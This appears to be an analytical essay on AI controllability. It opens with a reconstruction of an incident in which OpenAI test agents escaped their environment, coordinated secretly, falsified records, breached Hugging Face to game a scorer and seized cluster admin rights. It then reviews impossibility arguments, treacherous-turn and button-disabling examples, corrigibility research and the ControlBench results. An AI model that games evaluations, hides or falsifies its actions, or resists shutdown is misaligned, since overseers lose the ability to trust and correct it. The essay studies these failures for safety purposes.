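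Engineers can normally trust software telemetry because they are usually looking for faults, not for an opponent who might falsify the logs. These agents had a reason to change their records, because they expected the test's automated scorer to read them. By 19 July, agents had also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not report that they used them.

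Even so, nobody could have reconstructed the attack without records. Hugging Face had pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events before anyone knew whose agents were involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attribution on 20 July depended on records at both companies. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

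The reconstruction is a good example of observability as Majors defines it. Investigators could work out afterwards how many agents were sending each other messages, even though nobody had set up the records to count this. The message board was especially useful, although it was not telemetry. The agents had written it for their own purposes, and it survived because OpenAI copied the storage.

The investigators needed the agents' chains of thought to examine their motives. If OpenAI had kept only default traces, METR could have seen that many agents were using tools heavily, but not what they were trying to achieve. The Decoder reported that in July METR called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

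### Noticing

People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times before they connected their agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The history in the table comes only from OpenAI because METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected or responded to the incident.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
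| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared service failed, then signs that agents had taken it over | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests |

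OpenAI reports no alert between 7 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, and it was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in that attack. OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack because responders investigating this separate break-in found the credentials.

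OpenAI had software that could check chains of thought for misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests like ExploitGym. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found no sign that they tried to hide their reasoning. But it is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company worked out what to look for after it knew what had happened.

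An alert a day earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having "missed and failed to act on" warning signs, which are two different failures. Better alerts would have helped with the signs OpenAI missed, but on 27 June the alert worked, and people investigated and let the test continue.

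### Understanding

The staff who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board, and information about it was in OpenAI's records. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or see why the communication mattered.

The main obstacle to investigating the attack was the amount of text. There were about 1,300 transcripts, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. METR says the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens would contain about 1.5 million words and take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

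They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using an estimated $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. METR found that they made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. METR is therefore less confident in its findings than it would be for a simpler incident.

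Accounts of the agents' motive help show what people could infer from the records. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted to get the test answers from Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI likewise said in its August report that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR came to a different view. ExploitGym gives each agent a program to attack, and the agent has to submit a secret code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw the agent is supposed to use. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved.

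Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

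METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept searching. The tool calls alone would not have shown what the agents were searching for, since an agent looking for answers might open the same files as one looking for details of the scorer.

METR does not know why a large number of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also did not examine how the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI investigated this in its own records and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during one of the research model's training runs.

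### Stopping

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had set up, so responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

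To stop a model completely, a company has to know everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or its close relatives. It halted all training and use of the model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

OpenAI has since announced steps that add more recording and alerts. It is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company and end a test automatically if the person on call does not respond.

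OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about serious misbehaviour is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule the staff who investigated it would have had to pause the test.

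## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

OpenAI eventually shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Several writers argue that people could not shut down a system far more capable than themselves, and one says he has proved it.

### Bostrom's control problem

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry its usual name, the "control problem". The problem is how the makers of a superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, could keep it from harming their interests.

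Bostrom treats this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. Building a superintelligence involves two such problems. The project's funders must make sure that the developers act in the funders' interest, which is an old problem with familiar remedies. The project must then make sure that the AI acts in the project's interest, which Bostrom thinks requires new methods.

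Some of these methods are forms of capability control, which limits what the AI is able to do:

| Method | What the makers do |
|---|---|
| Boxing | Confine the AI so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels |
| Incentives | Arrange the AI's surroundings so that behaving well is its best way to get what it wants |
| Stunting | Limit the AI's thinking, for example with slow hardware or little data |
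| Tripwires | Test the AI, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of danger |

(Incentives fit the heading loosely, since an AI with good reasons not to do harm may still be able to.)

The alternative is motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals. Developers could specify rules or goals directly, give the AI very modest goals, or describe a procedure for working out what people would want. They could also start with a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent. Bostrom regards capability control as at best a temporary measure, so a lasting solution has to come from motivation selection.

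"Control" in Bostrom's "control problem" covers more than restraint. The problem would be solved if an AI reliably had the right goals, even if nobody could restrain it.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that the problem has no solution. He made the case first in a preprint (Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*) and then in a journal article (Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*). In the article, he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This problem is harder than Bostrom's because it requires people to stay in charge as well as unharmed. An AI that ran the world kindly and well could solve Bostrom's problem but not Yampolskiy's, because people would not be in control.

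He considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that simple systems can be controlled, and calls a fixed tic-tac-toe program fully controllable.

To separate the kinds of control, he imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Who decides where it stops |
|---|---|---|
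| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | The car, within the passenger's order |
| Aligned | Pulls in at a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a restroom | The car, using a guess about what the passenger wants |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger would benefit from a workout | The car |

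Yampolskiy says that in the last row the machine is in control of the person, so the table uses "control" for relations in both directions.

His central claim is that none of the four gives people both safety and control with 100% certainty. For explicit control, he offers a paradox modelled on "This sentence is false", in which somebody orders the AI to disobey. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled either way.

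The paradox of the order "Disobey!" does not depend on the machine's intelligence. Yampolskiy's example of explicit control today is Siri, and Siri could not comply with the order either. The paradox shows that no machine can comply with every sentence phrased as an order, but a car can still obey an order to stop. The paradox has no counterpart in Kalman's theory, where a target is always a state, because "Disobey!" does not specify a state.

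Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by responding to a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that beings who had changed that much would no longer be us, so an AI that served them would conflict with people as they are now. He says we are neither in control nor safe as long as the AI's values differ from ours.

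The part about control is true by definition, since someone who delegates every decision has given up control. The part about safety doesn't follow, and another of his examples is evidence against it. He observes that babies do not control their parents but are much better off with parents than without them.

Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes and gives no separate proof for them. He accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But in his conclusions he makes a much stronger claim about a safe design for superintelligence: "no such design is possible".

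Yampolskiy gets from one to the other by assuming that there is no such thing as partial safety when extinction is at stake. This assumption is unproven and hard to accept. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and a one-in-two risk both fall short of 100% safety, but the difference between them matters enormously. He seems to agree at the end of the paper, where he calls for more safety research because it can make AI safer in proportion to the effort.

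### What the theorems from control theory show

Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from 13 fields, including physics and moral philosophy. Many are not about control. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no voting method can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. That makes it hard to say whose wishes an AI should follow, no matter how well the AI obeys.

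Yampolskiy's passage on control theory defines controllability as the ability to move a system around its entire configuration space with a control signal, which is essentially Kalman's property. He notes that some systems lack it. He also notes that engineers can split any controlled system into a regulator and a part that makes decisions, and infers from this that control theory applies directly to superintelligence.

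The meaning of "control" changes here from whether people stay safe and in charge to whether each state can be reached with some input. The paper does not specify the states or inputs of a superintelligence, so nobody could apply Kalman's test to one.

Even if an AI system failed the test, that would not show it was dangerous. Suppose a single pipe always changes the water levels in two tanks by the same amount. The tanks fail the test because the pipe cannot change the difference between the levels, but this is harmless unless somebody needs to change that difference. Adding a second pipe to the first tank alone would make the tanks pass. Developers can also add inputs to an AI system, such as a spending limit or a way to edit its weights.

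Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that an operator can control the system in practice. The earlier one-number system that grew by a fifth at each step passed, but an operator with limited inputs could not bring it back once its value was beyond 5.

Even control engineers sometimes blur these ideas. Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, wrote in 2017 that the AI control problem comes from a "lack of controllability of machines". In the next sentence, which Yampolskiy also quotes, Chong described the risk as "instability (of sorts)", which Kalman's theory distinguishes from a lack of controllability.

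### The law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also relies on W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and animals. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator with few responses can narrow the range of outcomes. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under any one response, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

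Suppose a disturbance can set a dial to any of six positions, 0 to 5. An operator who sees the position can either leave it or turn it back by one. The operator can bring 0 and 1 to 0, 2 and 3 to 2, and 4 and 5 to 4. This leaves three outcomes, which is the six positions divided by the two responses, and no strategy leaves fewer. To bring the dial to 0 every time, the operator needs six responses, ranging from leaving it alone to turning it back by five.

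Ashby's law concerns the number of distinct responses, not intelligence. The number needed also depends on the operator's goal. If every position from 0 to 4 is safe, two responses are enough, because the operator only has to act when the dial is at 5. The law does not apply to a response that gives the same outcome whatever the disturbance. A reset button that returns the dial to 0 from any position can replace all six responses. Cutting the power to a computer likewise stops it, whichever of its billions of internal states it is in. A superintelligence might prevent people from cutting the power, but the difficulty would then come from its opposition, which Ashby's law does not cover.

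Yampolskiy makes two arguments from Ashby's work. In the first, people are the regulator and the AI is what they regulate. He says that people cannot model a superintelligence, and that Ashby showed a regulator needs a model. In the second, the AI is the regulator and the world supplies the disturbances. He says that the AI would need enormous variety to cope with them safely, and that nobody could limit such a system's outputs without taking that variety away. He does not count the disturbances, the responses or the acceptable outcomes in either argument, so Ashby's law gives no number for either.

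The claim about models comes from Roger Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. "Model" has a very weak meaning here, since the proof requires only that the regulator's response be a fixed function of the system's state. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm is a model in this sense, even though it has no understanding of the room.

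Thermostats also show that falling short of perfect control can matter little. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby argues that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because with no error it would have no information to act on. A thermostat has to let the room cool slightly before it turns the heating on, but the room stays comfortable.

### Undecidable questions about programs

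By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy infers that nobody can automatically test candidate AIs for safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues, whose proof he reproduces, reached a similar result about boxing. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could also be used to tell whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell this for every T, so no such checker exists.

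The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless. A cautious checker would reject some harmless programs. It might even reject every AI worth having, but that claim would need a separate argument.

Yampolskiy concedes that developers do not have to deal with arbitrary programs, because in theory they can design one with the safety properties they want. But he argues that safety researchers will probably not build the first AI with human-level general abilities. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop may draw up to 100, or about 1%. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, the chance that one of them builds the first such AI rises to about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, he says, people will face an arbitrary AI.

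The argument no longer relies on Rice's theorem at this point. An AI that nobody designed to be safe is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out proving things about a particular program. The estimate is also weak, because it treats conference-goers as equally likely to build the system, whereas a handful of companies train the leading models. He is right that developers know much less about a model they train than about one they design by hand.

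Yampolskiy also argues that nobody could predict a superintelligence's decisions without being just as intelligent. This argument applies at most to predicting each individual decision. A weak chess player who can't guess a strong program's next move can still predict that it will win, and that all its moves will be legal if the board software rejects illegal ones.

### One counterexample and the burden of proof

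Yudkowsky answered claims of this kind in a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He wrote that calling a friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, and that "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He also distinguished between proving something impossible from stated axioms and thinking "I can't see any way to do that". He still wasn't optimistic, because he thought it more likely that the problem could be solved but that nobody would get round to it in time.

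Yampolskiy replies that his paper is about impossibility in the first sense, the kind that has a proof. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the problem is solvable, and wants them to produce a working method. He adds that there are many separate obstacles, so removing one would leave others.

The first reply fails because Yampolskiy proves something much narrower than he concludes. The second is reasonable as a rule for deciding whether to build something dangerous. A company that wants to create a superintelligence should have to show that it can do so safely, rather than leaving critics to prove that it can't. But the lack of a proof that a problem is solvable doesn't prove it unsolvable. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they yield a proof of impossibility.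 The many obstacles add up only if each applies to the AI in question.

Yampolskiy quotes advice from the computer scientist Richard Lipton: when somebody proves that no method of type X solves a problem, look hard at methods outside X, because people who write such proofs are often careless about what X leaves out. In Rice's theorem, X is the set of procedures that judge every program correctly, which doesn't include a developer's checks on the one system they built.

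A single safe AI design would refute the claim that none exists, but it wouldn't force anyone to use it. Yampolskiy reproduces another writer's argument about a "global" control problem, which is to stop every advanced AI from escaping human control. Even if somebody built an AI and proved it safe, somebody else could copy the program, remove the safety features and release the result where nobody could recall it. "Control" here means power over everyone who might build or alter an AI.

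### The limits-to-control programme

Some researchers are trying to build a separate field around arguments like Yampolskiy's. Remmelt Ellen, one of the field's organisers, set out its aims and terms in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research (Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*). By July 2025 the entry had been renamed *Limits to Control*.

The programme defines control clearly. System A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's "desired subset of state space". This is closer to what safety requires than Kalman's property is, because it specifies who is in control and requires only that they can achieve the states they want. For example, people who want B to stay in a safe set of states control B if they can keep it there, even if they cannot move it to many other states.

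*Limits to Control* uses a minimal definition of safety, under which an AI is safe if its operations leave the environment within the range people need to survive. The paper's argument concerns "fully autonomous" AI, meaning a collection of artificial parts that goes on learning and maintaining itself without help from people or other living things. No present system comes close to this, because every data centre depends on people for power, repairs and new chips.

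An AI could cause the feared outcome without wanting anything bad. Hardware can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people. Ellen expects that parts whose side effects help them last and multiply would become more common, much as in evolution, and would slowly change the planet to suit machines. To prevent this, a control system would have to detect the AI's effects, model them, simulate where they lead, compare the results with what people need, and correct the difference. Each step has limits because sensors miss things and models leave things out.

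The programme's term "fundamental limit" uses the other sense of control, and means an absolute limit on the capacity to reach some states over others. Every physical system has such limits, and most are harmless. An argument from such a limit to disaster must also show that the AI's effects will leave the range people can survive and that no possible correction would prevent this. Ellen accepts that control is always incomplete, and asks whether people can have at least as much control as they need. That is the right question, but an inability to track every effect doesn't answer it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature in range without tracking any of the molecules.

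Critics have objected that a well-meaning and very capable AI would notice the danger and avoid it. Ellen replies that the AI would face the same limits, because monitoring all the side effects of one part requires many more parts, which have side effects of their own. This is a serious reply to anyone who wants a guarantee about every effect, but it is less convincing for the few large quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, that determine whether people survive.

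The result also depends heavily on the time allowed. The programme defines "long term" as forever in theory, but in practice it means over a thousand years in the older entry and hundreds in the newer one. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 0.1% every year, the total chance is about 26% over 300 years and 63% over 1,000, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds 0.2%, even over infinite time. Whether the risk falls fast enough to avoid eventual disaster is an empirical question.

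So far the programme consists mostly of definitions and questions. The announcement of a *limits to control workshop* calls its central claim a hypothesis that needs serious investigation. The host's page, HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, lists essays to read and forthcoming papers on control limits and on a logical framework. The announcement also says that "Even alignment relies on control", since researchers build mechanisms to bring an AI's impacts into line with human values. This is true in the programme's broad sense of "control", which includes motivation selection, but would be false if "control" meant restraining an AI against its will.

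### An agent that works against its overseers

The best argument for pessimism does not depend on these theorems. Suppose an AI has an aim that its overseers would block if they knew of it, and it can predict what they will check and how they will react. It can then choose actions that pass the checks. Bostrom calls one version of this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to resist its overseers.

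Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety if an AI can recognise tests and behave well during them. Suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that a new system has a dangerous aim. A safe system always passes their test, while a dangerous one passes half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about one in 9,000. But if a dangerous system would recognise the tests and always pass, the chance remains 10% however many tests the system passes.

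An AI could resist being interrupted without hating anyone or valuing its own survival for its own sake. Yampolskiy quotes an example of a robot that learns from rewards and has a red button people can press to interrupt it. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody presses the button, which happens 30% of the time. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 7 points on average. If it loses 1 point for disabling the button, it still earns 9. A robot that plans well and aims only to maximize its points will therefore disable the button.

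The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, gives three conditions for a control problem to arise: the AI's interests differ from its maker's, it wants more resources than its maker and weaker agents have, and it is more powerful than its maker. People can try to change or measure each condition, and none of them concerns whether every state is reachable. The third, relative power, also determined the outcome in the earlier example of two people pushing on one number, but the rank test does not measure it.

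This argument is a reason to judge every safety measure by how it would do against a capable opponent, but it does not prove that control is impossible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their test environment and some falsified records, which shows that part of the danger is real. But they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, so they are not an example of an AI that successfully hid its aims.

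Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. A strong chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a weaker one, and capability control is meant to keep the AI at a similar disadvantage. Nobody knows how long this could work against a system that keeps improving, so Bostrom put his long-term hopes in motivation selection. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, also in Yampolskiy's survey, are hopeful for the same reason. They say that controlling a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible, but that people have one advantage because they decide the system's goals.

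Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes to use that advantage by making the AI uncertain about what people want. A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason not to disable the button, because a press would show that the plan was bad. Yampolskiy quotes a limitation that researchers found in a model of this idea. If the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may do better to disable the button before doing so and then decide for itself.

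## A benchmark that defines controllability as obeying a stop order

Making a robot leave its off button alone is one part of a wider aim called corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require a corrigible AI to accept correction without resisting or manipulating its overseers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that people can still correct it and anything it builds.

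A recent benchmark, ControlBench, tests "controllability", but its results do not distinguish whether an agent obeys a stop order from whether people can stop it.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. Their agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. They look for a way of assigning utilities that meets five requirements:

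1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but it is hard to decide how large the second reward should be. The robot described earlier expected a press 30% of the time, earned 10 points for its task, and lost 1 point for disabling the button. Suppose it also earns c points for shutting down after a press. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3c and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot disables the button if c is below about 6.7. If c is above 10, the robot does better by provoking somebody into pressing the button, perhaps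 by misbehaving.

Between those values, this robot leaves the button alone. But the safe range shrinks as the robot loses fewer points for interfering. If it lost 0.1 points instead of 1 for disabling the button, c would have to be between about 9.7 and 10. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent resists shutdown if the reward is too small and seeks it if the reward is too large.

A more careful design, utility indifference, sets the shutdown reward equal to the reward the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent then has no reason to give up any reward to cause or prevent a press. But it also won't give up even a little reward to make the machines it builds obey the button, so it fails the fourth requirement.

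It can also fail the third. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the coin. Suppose it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed. The adjustment would also give it 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm.

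Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They added that even "shut down" is hard to define. If an agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to run for days.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) disputes the third requirement. It argues that an AI that wants to shut down is fairly safe, because it will press its own shutdown button if it can reach it, and will shut down rather than do harm if it escapes. This is persuasive when the AI can reach the button, but Soares and colleagues were worried about an AI that can't, and so has to make somebody else want to press it.

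They also reject the idea of adding penalties for deception and leaving the agent's other incentives alone. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would search for ways of doing so that the penalty did not cover. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a very intelligent system might get around limits that looked solid to its makers. (AI control research starts from the possibility that developers end up with such a system anyway.)

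### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility in terms of what a system does instead of what it wants. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after the user has told it to stop. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the user asks.
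- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, shutting down would be better than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** shutting down is, on average, no worse for the user than a neutral outcome, which counts as zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the user an average utility of at least zero. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant user asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user's average utility is therefore at least what it would be if the system shut down every time, which is zero or above because the system is cautious.

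Suppose that letting an agent continue is worth 4 to the user in half of all cases and −6 in the other half, while shutting it down is worth 0. If the agent always continues, the average is −1. If it obeys stop orders and the user notices every bad case, the average is 2. If the user never notices the bad cases, the average is −1 however obedient the agent is. It is also −1 if the agent makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down is worth −10, because even a user who notices the bad cases then prefers −6 to −10 and never orders a shutdown.

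Carey and Everitt therefore describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and a particular person. This property doesn't rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate the user into giving it more computing power, as long as the user was better off overall.

An agent could also shut down in the right cases by working out what the user wants, without listening to anyone. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment and prove that it also benefits the user if the agent is cautious. But such an agent might not respond properly if the user changed their mind. An obedient agent leaves the user at least as well off as shutting down would, even after the user's wishes change, as long as the user stays vigilant.

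In the model, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself are separate events. An agent might decide to shut down but fail because it has set up other agents that keep running. A person might pull the plug, which stops the machine whatever the agent has decided. "Obedience" here requires only that shutdown follow the request, so a machine with a working plug can be obedient even if the agent inside it would have refused.

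The main limitation is that vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the user. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for producing shutdown instructable agents needs a specification of this as an input. They concede that anyone who could provide one could simply build an agent to pursue what is good for the user.

### Five ranked rewards

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026) restates the five requirements and proves that no single reward signal can meet them across a broad class of situations, including some where the agent can tamper with its own reward.

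Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate rewards, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The weights on these rewards have to be far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one.

Suppose the task reward lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1. Give waiting for approval a weight of 43, truthfulness 22 and avoiding irreversible changes 21. Acting without approval changes the first reward from 1 to −1, which costs the agent 86. The most it could gain from the other three is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits. (Waiting leaves the off switch as it was, so the second reward can't favour acting.)

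Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the model's requirements for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or violate them and do good on average. To show that the five rewards also benefit people, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do. Nayebi also says that the result is not a ready-made solution for current language models, which do not have five cleanly separated rewards.

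### Runtime controllability

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, ask whether operators can control the agents that companies already run, whereas work on shutdown buttons mostly concerns the incentives of an idealised agent. By "controllability" they mean runtime controllability, a deployed system's ability to "yield to explicit runtime authority", so that somebody can halt, override, redirect or constrain it when an order conflicts with its task.

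The paper says a controllable system needs five properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authority | Higher-priority orders prevail over users' goals and the agent's plans |
| Interruptibility | A stop order halts the work in time, including any that the agent has delegated |
| Runtime enforceability | The system blocks forbidden actions during use, instead of relying on training to discourage them |
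| Persistence | An order stays in force through long tasks, and the agent can't forget or bypass it |
| Auditability | Logs let people check afterwards how the system handled each order |

An agent could provide authority and persistence itself if it is disposed to remember and follow its orders. Enforceability depends more on the systems around the agent, such as a program that refuses to carry out a forbidden command. The definition covers both the agent's disposition and outside enforcement, since an agent can "yield" by choice and an operator can "halt" one that hasn't yielded.

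Li and colleagues sketch a design in which every action passes through a control layer that can block, redirect, pause or end it. They present this as a goal for future work and have not built it.

### ControlBench and its results

ControlBench tests how far current agents fall short of controllability. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with software that others rely on, running commands without permission, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules or monitoring, and gathering information about internal systems. Language models wrote and filtered a large pool of candidate tasks, then people revised them and chose the final set.

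According to the paper, each task combines a goal, a restriction such as a stop order or a limit on permissions, a forbidden behaviour, and a criterion for judging the result. The researchers gave the tasks to agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use files, commands and the web. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is several releases older than GPT-6 Astra. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where the researchers had planted fake passwords and keys.

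The researchers tested three versions. One had no added safeguards. The second, SafeSkills, added safety instructions and checks from a public directory. The third, AutoSkills, automatically selected safety instructions for each task and wrote new ones after sessions that went badly.

The table shows the share of tasks the agent failed. The paper's text gives no separate rates for the last three categories, so the fourth row is calculated from the other figures.

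| Category | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering internal information | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Extracting hidden instructions | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Average of the other three | about 0.49 | about 0.42 | about 0.43 |
| All 900 tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Gathering internal information, which the paper calls "internal reconnaissance", had the highest failure rate and barely moved. A fall of 0.03 is only four or five tasks out of 150, which could easily be chance. (The caption of the figure showing these results mentions seven risk categories, but the benchmark has six.)

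Li and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to the safeguards, but the agents with safeguards also had 600 seconds per session instead of 900 and at most five retries instead of eight. Having less time to do harm might account for some of the improvement.

### Obeying, refusing and being stopped

Li and colleagues describe their failure rate as a "failure-to-yield metric". Their formula counts a failure when an agent makes material progress towards the forbidden behaviour despite the restriction. But another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each run by whether the agent's behaviour was harmful. The judge received the attacker's goal and the full transcript. Li and colleagues don't mention giving it a separate statement of the order the agent was supposed to obey, or checking its labels against human judgements.

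It is also unclear how many tasks contained an order. Li and colleagues accepted restrictions that were "explicit or implicit", and the paper's six abridged sample tasks show no stop order. One, from the category with the 0.93 failure rate, asks the agent to read system messages and list the loaded components to diagnose a driver conflict. A technician might do this routinely, and it is disobedience only if someone has forbidden it.

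A low failure rate could reflect obedience to an operator or refusal of harmful requests, and neither of these is the same as an operator's ability to halt the process from outside. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to send a shop's customer list to a stranger. The prompt also says that the agent must stop work if it finds a notice from the administrator, and there is such a notice in the folder with the list. Four agents might behave as follows:

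| What happens | Does the agent obey the stop order? | Does it refuse the harmful request? | Does something outside stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declines at once and never opens the folder | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| The agent opens the list, sees the notice and stops | Yes | No | Not needed |
| The agent ignores the notice, but a separate program ends its process before it sends anything | No | No | Yes |
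| The agent ignores the notice and sends the list | No | No | No |

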